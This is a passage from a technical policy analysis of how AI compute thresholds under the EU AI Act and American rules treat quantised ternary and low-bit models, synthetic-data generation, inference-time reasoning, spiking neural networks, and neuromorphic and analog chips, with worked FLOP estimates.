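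A codebook gets closer to that limit by rounding weights together. One version replaces each group of eight weights with the closest of 65,536 stored lists of eight numbers. Recording a list's position in the codebook takes 16 bits, so each weight still takes 2 bits. The best codebook method raised Phi-4-mini's 2-bit score on question answering from 29.3 to 63.3 without further training.

Scores on mathematics and programming fell much more, and they depended heavily on the sample of text that the software used to decide how to round. Phi-4-mini scored 12.2 when the sample was ordinary web text, compared with 73.2 at 16 bits. It scored 37.4 when the sample was worked reasoning problems, but lost almost 5 points on question answering.

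Further training recovers some of the loss because the numbers that can still be adjusted can compensate for the rounding. Sukthanker and colleagues kept each group of weights assigned to the same codebook entry and trained only the values of the entries, using the 16-bit model as a teacher. Training the version that had been rounded with reasoning problems as the sample text raised its score on school mathematics from 54.1 to 62.5 and on programming from 20.7 to 36.6.

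*pQuant* (2026) reports that further training of a finished model works well at 4 to 8 bits but often cannot recover accuracy below 2, and it favours training at low precision from the start. In *GSQ*, Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about rounding. Their method learns which value each weight should take, one part of the network at a time. Their ternary versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B outperform versions made with older methods that round each weight separately, even when those methods use 2 bits.

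### Large models released in low-bit form

Some leading developers now do the rounding themselves. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with most of its weights in the 4-bit format MXFP4, so that the model fits on one 80 GB chip. In November 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, most of them stored as 4-bit integers. Both companies adapted their models to 4-bit weights after conventional pre-training, so most of the operations in their training counts used ordinary precision.

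Outside groups convert models to even lower precision. Dadgarnia and colleagues say that 2- to 3-bit versions of large open models are now common, and they applied their own method to Kimi K2.5, the successor to K2 Thinking. Researchers have also made ternary and 1-bit versions of Llama 70B, and an earlier project, QMoE, compressed a trillion-parameter model to less than 1 bit per weight. These are all research conversions of models that others had already trained. They show that rounding at this scale is possible, but they provide little evidence of how a model of that size would perform if a developer trained it with ternary weights.

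### Counting further training: the one-third rule

The EU's guidelines treat further training differently depending on who does it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that if the original developer does it, the result remains the same model. The operations then count toward that model's total. OpenAI's and Moonshot's 4-bit training falls under this rule.

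Anyone else becomes the provider of a new model only if they significantly change the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third is 4.2 × 10^24 operations. By the usual formula, another company could train the model on 10 trillion more tokens before reaching that threshold, two and a half times as many as BitNet b1.58 2B4T was pre-trained on.

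Real repairs are far smaller. Sukthanker and colleagues used about 8.3 × 10^18 operations to train the Phi-4-mini codebook. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^22 operations for a model without systemic risk. The repair was about 4,000 times below that. Training all of the model's weights took roughly twice as many operations in the same study, so it would also be far below the limit.

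A modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data, unless the original model already had systemic risk. In that case, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has systemic risk, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission.

The rule leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 operations. Suppose a company takes a 16-bit model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 0.2 × 10^25 to turn it into a ternary one. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the company normally doesn't become a provider because the modification took less than a third of the original training compute. If the modification takes 0.4 × 10^25 operations instead, the company does become a provider. Paragraph 121 then seems to count the original training toward the new model's total, because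 the new model started from existing weights, which brings it to 1.3 × 10^25 and above the threshold.

The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the test today, and it may change the test. A borderline case would probably start with talks between the company and the AI Office. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them now that it can impose fines.

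### When running a model counts as training

Under paragraphs 119 and 120 of the guidelines, the compute used to run a model counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold when the model generates non-public synthetic data for training. This includes the compute used to generate samples that the developer discards.

These forward passes can outweigh the training itself. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens and its developer trains it on the best trillion, the count is:

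generating: 2 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 1.4 × 10^24

training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^23

More than three quarters of the operations come from running the model. The developer could run it with 4-bit weights to save money, but counting operations equally at every precision still gives 1.4 × 10^24. If the developer uses the savings to generate more text, the count rises with the extra tokens.

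Paragraph 122 excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. A developer who published all 10 trillion tokens could therefore subtract the 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP from the total, although the model would be equally capable.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on answers it has generated itself. Paragraphs 119 to 122 don't mention reinforcement learning, but the answers are non-public text that the model learns from, so the forward passes that generate them probably count too. Generation makes up a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every answer, and 40% if it discards half of them.

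It is less clear whether the compute for a separate model that grades the answers counts. Paragraph 122 excludes the compute used to train it but doesn't mention the compute used to run it, which paragraph 119 would include because it generally counts everything that contributes to capabilities. It is also unclear what counts toward the lower threshold of 10^23, which covers only compute that contributes directly to updating parameters. Generating an answer might count because the update depends on it, or only the update itself might count.

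Developers should calculate the operations in these forward passes from the number of tokens, not from chip time. A chip that generates text spends much of its time reading weights from memory, so it achieves a much smaller share of its peak speed than in training. An estimate based on chip-hours would greatly overstate the operations if it assumed the 40% utilisation of a typical training run.

### Cheaper reasoning and the training count

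Most of the text that a model generates is never used to train it, and the operations that produce this text don't count towards the threshold. A 20,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2.8 × 10^15 operations, so a billion such answers take 2.8 × 10^24, over a fifth of the 1.26 × 10^25 used in training. If 4-bit weights halve the price of a token, users can buy twice as much reasoning for the same money and may get better answers, but the model's official compute figure doesn't change.

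Erben and colleagues list inference-time reasoning among the developments that have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. Low precision weakens it further, by an amount that depends on the bit width. At 2 bits, a model can write so much more that the savings from low precision disappear. On tasks where Alimaskina and colleagues found the 2-bit models unstable, the average reasoning length rose from about 1,800 to 12,200 tokens, and the models took more than four times as long as at 16 bits. Many got stuck in loops, sometimes after finding the right answer.

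Extra reasoning didn't help much either. When Alimaskina and colleagues raised the token limit from 4,000 to 32,000 on a test of graduate-level science, Qwen3-32B became more accurate at 16 bits, but its 2-bit version hardly improved. The concern that low precision makes long reasoning easier to run therefore applies mainly to 4-bit models, which keep most of their ability. Large companies also gain less from low precision than individual users do, because they process many requests at once. On the easiest tasks, the 2-bit models ran 2.6 times as fast as the 16-bit ones when answering one request at a time, but only 1.4 times as fast with eight at once, because each read of the weights then serves all eight requests.

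Better software could still make very low-bit models more useful after their release. Lotfi and colleagues made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely in a 3-bit model's reasoning, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose by up to 14 points. Alimaskina and colleagues used a program that stopped loops and either accepted an earlier answer or restarted the problem at 16 bits, which raised Qwen3-8B's score from 17.2 to 74.2. Neither method involves training, so neither would add to the operations counted toward a threshold.

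The usual reply, made by Heim and Koessler, is that a threshold is only a first filter. Erben and colleagues suggest using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On this view, the FLOP count doesn't have to predict what a model can do with a year's worth of cheaper reasoning, because evaluators can test that directly in the selected models.

This is a good answer for models above the threshold if evaluators allow enough reasoning. If they stop a model after 4,000 tokens and users can soon afford 32,000, the test will miss some of its abilities. The answer is weaker for a model that falls just below the threshold and catches up by reasoning for longer, because no evaluation is required unless the European Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. The three American states lack the power to make such a designation.

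## What carries over to spiking networks and other designs

Ternary models simplify the weights and keep ordinary 8-bit activations. Spiking neural networks simplify the activations instead, and their weights are usually ordinary numbers. A neuron can only send a pulse, called a spike, or stay silent, and it builds up its output over several time steps. Additions replace multiplications here too, but the number of additions depends on how often the neurons fire, which nobody knows until the network runs.

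### How a spiking neuron works

A spiking neuron keeps a running total called its membrane potential. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, analyse the simplest kind, the integrate-and-fire neuron. It does three things at every time step:

1. Integrate: for each spike that arrives, add the weight of its connection to the potential.
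2. Fire: if the potential has reached a threshold, send a spike.
3. Reset: after firing, subtract the threshold from the potential.

Take a neuron with a threshold of 1 and the three weights used earlier, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.2:

| Time step | Spikes arrive at weights | Potential after adding | Fires? | Potential after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 1.6 | Yes | 0.6 |
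| 3 | −0.6 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 4 | none | 0 | No | 0 |

Each arriving spike triggers one addition, known as a synaptic operation, so this neuron performs four. In general:

synaptic operations = connections × firing rate × time steps

The firing rate is the share of inputs that spike in an average time step. Here it is 4 out of 12, or 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 × 4 = 4. Many spiking neurons also leak, which means they lose a fixed fraction of their potential at each step. Computing the leak takes one multiplication per neuron per step, which is negligible when each neuron has thousands of connections.

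The next table applies the formula to a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the same size as the earlier ternary layer. The time steps and firing rates come from three cases that Yan and colleagues use to represent an idealised, a typical and an accuracy-focused network.

| Layer | Time steps | Firing rate | Additions per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary | n/a | n/a | up to 16.8 million |
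| Spiking, idealised | 2 | 2% | 0.7 million |
| Spiking, typical | 4 | 10% | 6.7 million |
| Spiking, accuracy-focused | 32 | 20% | 107 million |

All four layers have the same number of connections, but the highest spiking count is 160 times the lowest.

### Why parameters and tokens are no longer enough

The usual formula, 6*ND*, uses only the number of parameters and training tokens. On a chip that skips silent inputs, a spiking network's count also depends on the number of time steps and the firing rate, which changes with the data. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the same network design with five time steps fired at 7.1% on images from 10 categories and at 9.5% on images from 100. The count was therefore 34% higher on the harder task, which is more than the 30% error the European Commission allows.

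Researchers already have a standard way to report these numbers. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for neuromorphic computing, the field that builds chips and algorithms modeled on the brain. It records accuracy, memory use, the share of silent neurons and three counts of synaptic operations. The dense count includes every connection, as on hardware that can't skip zeros. The other two leave out operations on zeros and count multiply-accumulates and plain additions separately.

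Operation counts per run can mislead readers about the total, as an example from NeuroBench shows. In a test of recognising spoken words, a conventional network needed 7.85 million multiply-accumulates per run and a spiking network only 0.365 million additions. But the conventional network processed the whole recording in one run, while the spiking network took 200 runs, for a total of 73 million additions. Even if each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, the spiking network performed nearly five times as many. It was also less accurate, at 93.5% on the original vocabulary compared with 97.1%, so ranking the two by total operations would place the less accurate network higher.

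### Time steps and activation bits

The number of time steps limits how many values a spiking neuron can represent, as the number of bits does for an ordinary activation. A neuron that can fire at most once per step can send from 0 to *T* spikes over *T* steps, which gives *T* + 1 possible values. An ordinary activation needs log2(*T* + 1) bits, rounded up, to represent that many values. Three time steps therefore correspond to 2 bits, 15 to 4 bits and 255 to 8 bits. Each extra bit roughly doubles the number of steps.

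Other codes need fewer steps. *SpikingBrain*, a family of spiking language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), halves the number by allowing negative as well as positive spikes. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) takes a similar approach. *SpikingBrain* also describes a code in which each step stands for one binary digit, so 8 bits need only 8 steps. An activation of 5 takes five spikes in the simple code but only two in the binary one, for 4 and 1. The same activation can therefore trigger either five additions per connection or two, depending on a coding choice that doesn't change what the network computes.

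More time steps can improve accuracy, but with quickly diminishing returns. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Yan and colleagues' spiking model scored 66.5% with one time step, 89.9% with three and 91.6% with 15. Multiplying the number of steps by the measured firing rates gives about one addition per connection at three steps and 4.6 at 15. Going from three steps to 15 therefore added 1.7 points of accuracy but took about four and a half times as many operations.

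### Energy compared with quantised networks

As with ternary models, fewer multiplications don't guarantee lower energy use. *Sustainable AI* (2025) explains that on specialised chips, reading memory and moving data use more energy than arithmetic. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) describes one estimate of four memory accesses per multiply-accumulate and three per addition. By that estimate, a connection that triggers five additions needs 15 accesses, compared with four for a single multiply-accumulate.

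Several hardware studies find smaller energy savings from spiking networks than simple operation counts suggest. *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (2023) compared published savings with detailed simulations of two chip designs and found large differences. In *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023), a conventional layer used 1.84 times as much energy as a spiking layer run for a single time step. With two time steps, the spiking layer would use more than the conventional one.

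Yan and colleagues make the fairest comparison because they pair each spiking network with a quantised one whose activations can take the same number of values. Their energy estimates include arithmetic, memory and traffic between parts of the chip. With five time steps and typical neuromorphic hardware, the spiking network uses less energy only if its firing rate is below about 5.7%. Language models fire far more often than that:

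| Network | Time steps | Firing rate | Energy relative to quantised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 10 categories | 3 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| Image classifier, 10 categories | 7 | 8.2% | 2.24 |
| Film-review model | 3 | 34% | 1.50 |
| Film-review model | 15 | 30% | 3.76 |
| Llama-2 7B | 15 | not given | 3.79 |

For the language models, the ratio is close to the number of time steps divided by the equivalent number of bits. With 15 steps and 4 bits, that is 3.75.

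*Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) finds the opposite for image classifiers. In its simulations, spiking networks used 2.6 to 2.7 times less energy than conventional ones at 16 time steps, and 4.3 to 4.5 times less at four. It compares two accelerators, one built for each kind of network, which may explain much of the disagreement. Yan and colleagues assume that sending a bit as a spike takes 12 times as much energy as sending it in a dense stream. When they assumed equal energy for both, the spiking network used less energy in all 12 of their image tests instead of one. Which network uses less energy depends heavily on the chip, so energy would be a poor way to convert synaptic operations into FLOP for legal purposes.

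*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, shows that a design can use more operations but less power. The model encodes each 8-bit activation over seven time steps, and 64.3% of the steps are silent. That leaves an average of 2.5 additions per connection, slightly more than the two operations in a multiply-accumulate. Yet in simulation, the spiking circuit drew 46.5% less power than an 8-bit integer design at the same clock speed. Power is energy per second, however, and the circuit handles the seven steps one after another. If it takes longer to finish the same work, it will save less energy, or possibly none.

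### Training a spiking network on GPUs

The energy argument is about running a network, but compute thresholds apply to training, and developers mostly train spiking networks on ordinary GPUs. A neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at its firing threshold and is flat everywhere else, so, like BitNet's rounding, it has no useful slope. The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The neurons still send real spikes in the forward pass, but the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve in place of the jump.

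Training this way loses the benefit of silent neurons. As Yik and colleagues mention, a GPU can run a spiking network as dense matrix multiplication, in which case it multiplies by the zeros as well as the ones. The gradients are ordinary floating-point numbers, so the backward pass is dense too. If the software goes through the time steps one by one, it repeats all three matrix products at each step:

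training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × time steps

This total doesn't depend on the firing rate, so the developer can calculate it in advance. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, four time steps take 134 million operations in the forward pass. At a 10% firing rate, an event-driven chip would need 6.7 million additions, a twentieth as many.

Pan and colleagues avoid repeating the computation for each time step during training. Their software adds up a neuron's input over all the time steps, divides the total by the threshold and rounds the result to get the number of spikes. It spreads those spikes over time only when the finished model runs on suitable hardware. Training therefore takes one pass, so the usual 6*ND* formula applies again.

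This creates a new way for two nearly identical models to end up on opposite sides of a threshold. Suppose 6*ND* comes to 0.5 × 10^25 and the network uses four time steps. A developer who collapses the steps performs 0.5 × 10^25 operations, and one who simulates them separately performs 2 × 10^25. The extra operations probably add little or no capability if the neurons don't leak, since simulating the steps separately produces mostly the same spike counts. The Commission's guidelines don't mention time steps. Until they do, the cautious approach is to report every operation the GPUs perform and state the number of time steps, so the AI Office can see why the total is high.

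### The largest spiking language models

The largest spiking language models of 2025 and 2026 began as conventional models. The three models below that were trained directly with spikes are *BiSpikCLM* (2026), *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) and the model in *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026). The table uses the standard formula for all totals, but the real totals for these three would be several times higher if the software repeated the computation at each time step. *BiSpikCLM* also learns from a teacher model, whose operations the table leaves out.

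| Model | Starting point | Tokens in spiking project | Operations in spiking project |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B | 160 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 150 billion | 6.3 × 10^21 |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B | Qwen3-4B | 14 billion, before fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| BiSpikCLM, 1.3 billion parameters | Spiking training with a teacher | 25 billion | 2.0 × 10^20 |
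| SymbolicLight V1, 194 million parameters | Trained directly | 3 billion | 3.5 × 10^18 |
| Winner-Take-All, 1 billion parameters | Trained directly | 0.5 billion | 3.0 × 10^18 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B on 18 trillion tokens had already taken about 7.6 × 10^23 operations. This brings the total for the largest SpikingBrain model to about 7.7 × 10^23, which is above the Commission's 10^23 threshold and about one-thirteenth of 10^25. The conversion added about 1.5%, so it would be far below the one-third threshold for people who modify someone else's model.

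The added training mainly served to replace the attention mechanism with one that handles long texts more efficiently, and most of it was not spiking training. Converting the 7-billion-parameter model to spikes took about an hour and a half on a single GPU. SpikingBrain-7B is therefore closer to a model rounded to 8 bits after training than to BitNet, which was trained with ternary weights from the start.

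SpikingBrain-7B's results also fell as its operation count rose. It scored 65.8% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Pan and colleagues measured this before adding the spikes, so the new attention mechanism is the more likely reason for the drop. Whatever the reason, the extra training can't have added the capability that a ranking by operations would suggest.

Chip time gives an independent check on the compute used for SpikingBrain2.0. Its language model took 4,656 A100-hours, enough for at most 5.2 × 10^21 operations at the A100's full speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s.

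So far, no spiking language model seems to have become highly capable through spiking training. Hardware is also an obstacle. *SpikeToken* (2026) notes that each parameter needs its own synapse on a neuromorphic chip, and modern language models have more parameters than the largest current systems have synapses.

### Learning on the chip

Some neuromorphic chips can learn without a GPU by changing their weights as they run, using only information available at each connection. One common rule strengthens a connection when its spike arrives just before the neuron fires and weakens it when the spike arrives just after. This learning uses no backward pass, and the same spikes that produce the chip's answers also train it.

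A regulator could count the additions and weight updates on a chip that keeps learning, but wouldn't know when to stop counting. California's total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, and the EU's is cumulative. Read literally, both totals could grow for as long as the chip learns. The law would need to set a reporting date or require developers to recalculate the total after a certain amount of change.

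Continuous learning could become a problem for compute thresholds in a data centre, but not in a single medical implant or drone. Yan and colleagues estimate that an addition takes about 0.054 picojoules on a 22 nm chip. If all power went to additions, a one-watt device would need about 17,000 years to perform 10^25 of them, while a one-megawatt installation would need six days.

### Are compute thresholds inapplicable?

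In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic systems. They say these systems compute with sparse events, perform tasks with very few FLOPs and could escape rules that treat the number of operations as a sign of capability. Their main evidence is IBM's NorthPole research chip, which they report is about 73 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia H100.

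NorthPole is a poor example for this argument because its operations are easy to count. The figure comes from *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024), which describes running an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters and 4-bit weights and activations. Each of the chip's 256 cores performs 4,096 operations per clock cycle at that precision. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) rates a rack of 288 cards at 115 × 10^15 operations per second. "Brain-inspired" here means that the chip keeps memory next to its arithmetic circuits, and the model it ran doesn't use spikes.

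Kashif and colleagues write that such systems have no one-to-one mapping to FLOP, and estimate from "synaptic events" that NorthPole needs about a hundred times fewer operations than the H100. But both chips ran the same model, so by the usual rule each token takes about 6 billion operations on either chip, regardless of how much energy each operation uses.

The factor of 73 also depends on the setup IBM's team chose, in which the H100 answered one request at a time while the NorthPole system handled 28.

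| GPU and number of simultaneous requests | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 1 | 0.58 | 72.7 times |
| H100, 16 | 4.78 | 8.8 times |
| L4, 64 | 19.18 | 2.2 times |

NorthPole reached 42.19 tokens per second per watt and responded faster than any of the GPUs. The GPUs had to use 16-bit activations because Appuswamy and colleagues knew of no GPU software for 4-bit ones. They attribute NorthPole's performance mainly to its fast on-chip memory and only secondarily to low precision.

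More importantly, all of these figures are for running a finished model. IBM's team first trained it in 16-bit precision on a trillion tokens of code, which took about 1.8 × 10^22 operations. They then adapted it to 4 bits with another 8.5 billion tokens, which added less than 1% to that total. A compute threshold would apply to this model as it does to any other. Kashif and colleagues also cite the IBM paper to support their claim that neuromorphic systems learn continuously, but the weights it describes stay fixed after the software loads them onto the chip.

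They raise a similar concern about export controls, which they think could miss neuromorphic chips entirely. But the American performance score is simple to calculate for NorthPole. A rack performs 60 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, or about 208 trillion per card. Multiplying 208 by the bit length of 8 gives a score of about 1,700, roughly a third of the 4,800 at which the main controls began in 2023. NorthPole falls below the limit because it performs fewer operations per second than an H100.

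Kashif and colleagues make a stronger case about chips that keep learning after release. They suggest recording how many weights change over a given period, which many neuromorphic chips could do by raising a one-bit flag at each update. If the count rose suddenly, an auditor would know that the system may no longer be the one officials tested. The count would be useful, though it measures change rather than capability.

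Their other proposal, to publish the energy used per answer, would be less useful for identifying dangerous models, because systems with similar abilities can use very different amounts of energy. They report that Intel's Loihi 2 chip uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while GPUs with similar accuracy use 10 to 30 millijoules, at least 4,000 times as much.

### Other designs

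Several other designs also depart from ordinary multiplication with dense weights. In most of them the operation count survives:

| Design | Is an operation count still defined? | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Binary activations | Yes | Two operations per weight, as usual |
| Language models without matrix multiplication | Yes | Additions and element-by-element products, or the equivalent dense operations |
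| Mixture-of-experts | Yes | Only the parameters active for each token |
| Analog in-memory chips | Only by convention | The operations a digital chip would need |

With binary activations, each multiplication becomes either adding a weight or skipping it. NeuroBench counts these operations as additions, whether or not the network is a spiking network. The usual formula works for networks without time steps.

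Language models that avoid matrix multiplication typically combine ternary weights with a replacement for attention that uses elementwise multiplication. The sums in the ternary layers still have one term per weight, so the operation count for those layers is the same as for BitNet. The developer may likewise have trained them with ordinary matrix products.

Unlike a spiking network, a mixture-of-experts model usually activates a fixed number of parameters for each token. SpikingBrain-76B, which uses a mixture-of-experts design, activates 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters. Counting all 76 billion would put its additional training at 7.3 × 10^22 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^22.

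Analog in-memory chips are the hardest case. They store each weight as the electrical conductance of a component. A voltage across the component produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents from many components add up on a shared wire. The total current gives the dot product, so the chip needs no digital multiplications or additions to compute it. Yik and colleagues designed NeuroBench's first set of metrics for digital networks with time steps and have not yet defined them for analog ones.

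For an analog chip, a developer can still count two operations per weight, the number a digital chip would need, and most analog systems run models trained digitally. But if a developer trained a large model on analog hardware, neither the EU's definition nor the American wording would be easy to apply, because currents and voltages aren't floating-point numbers or integers. A rule for analog chips would have to state explicitly that it counts equivalent digital operations.
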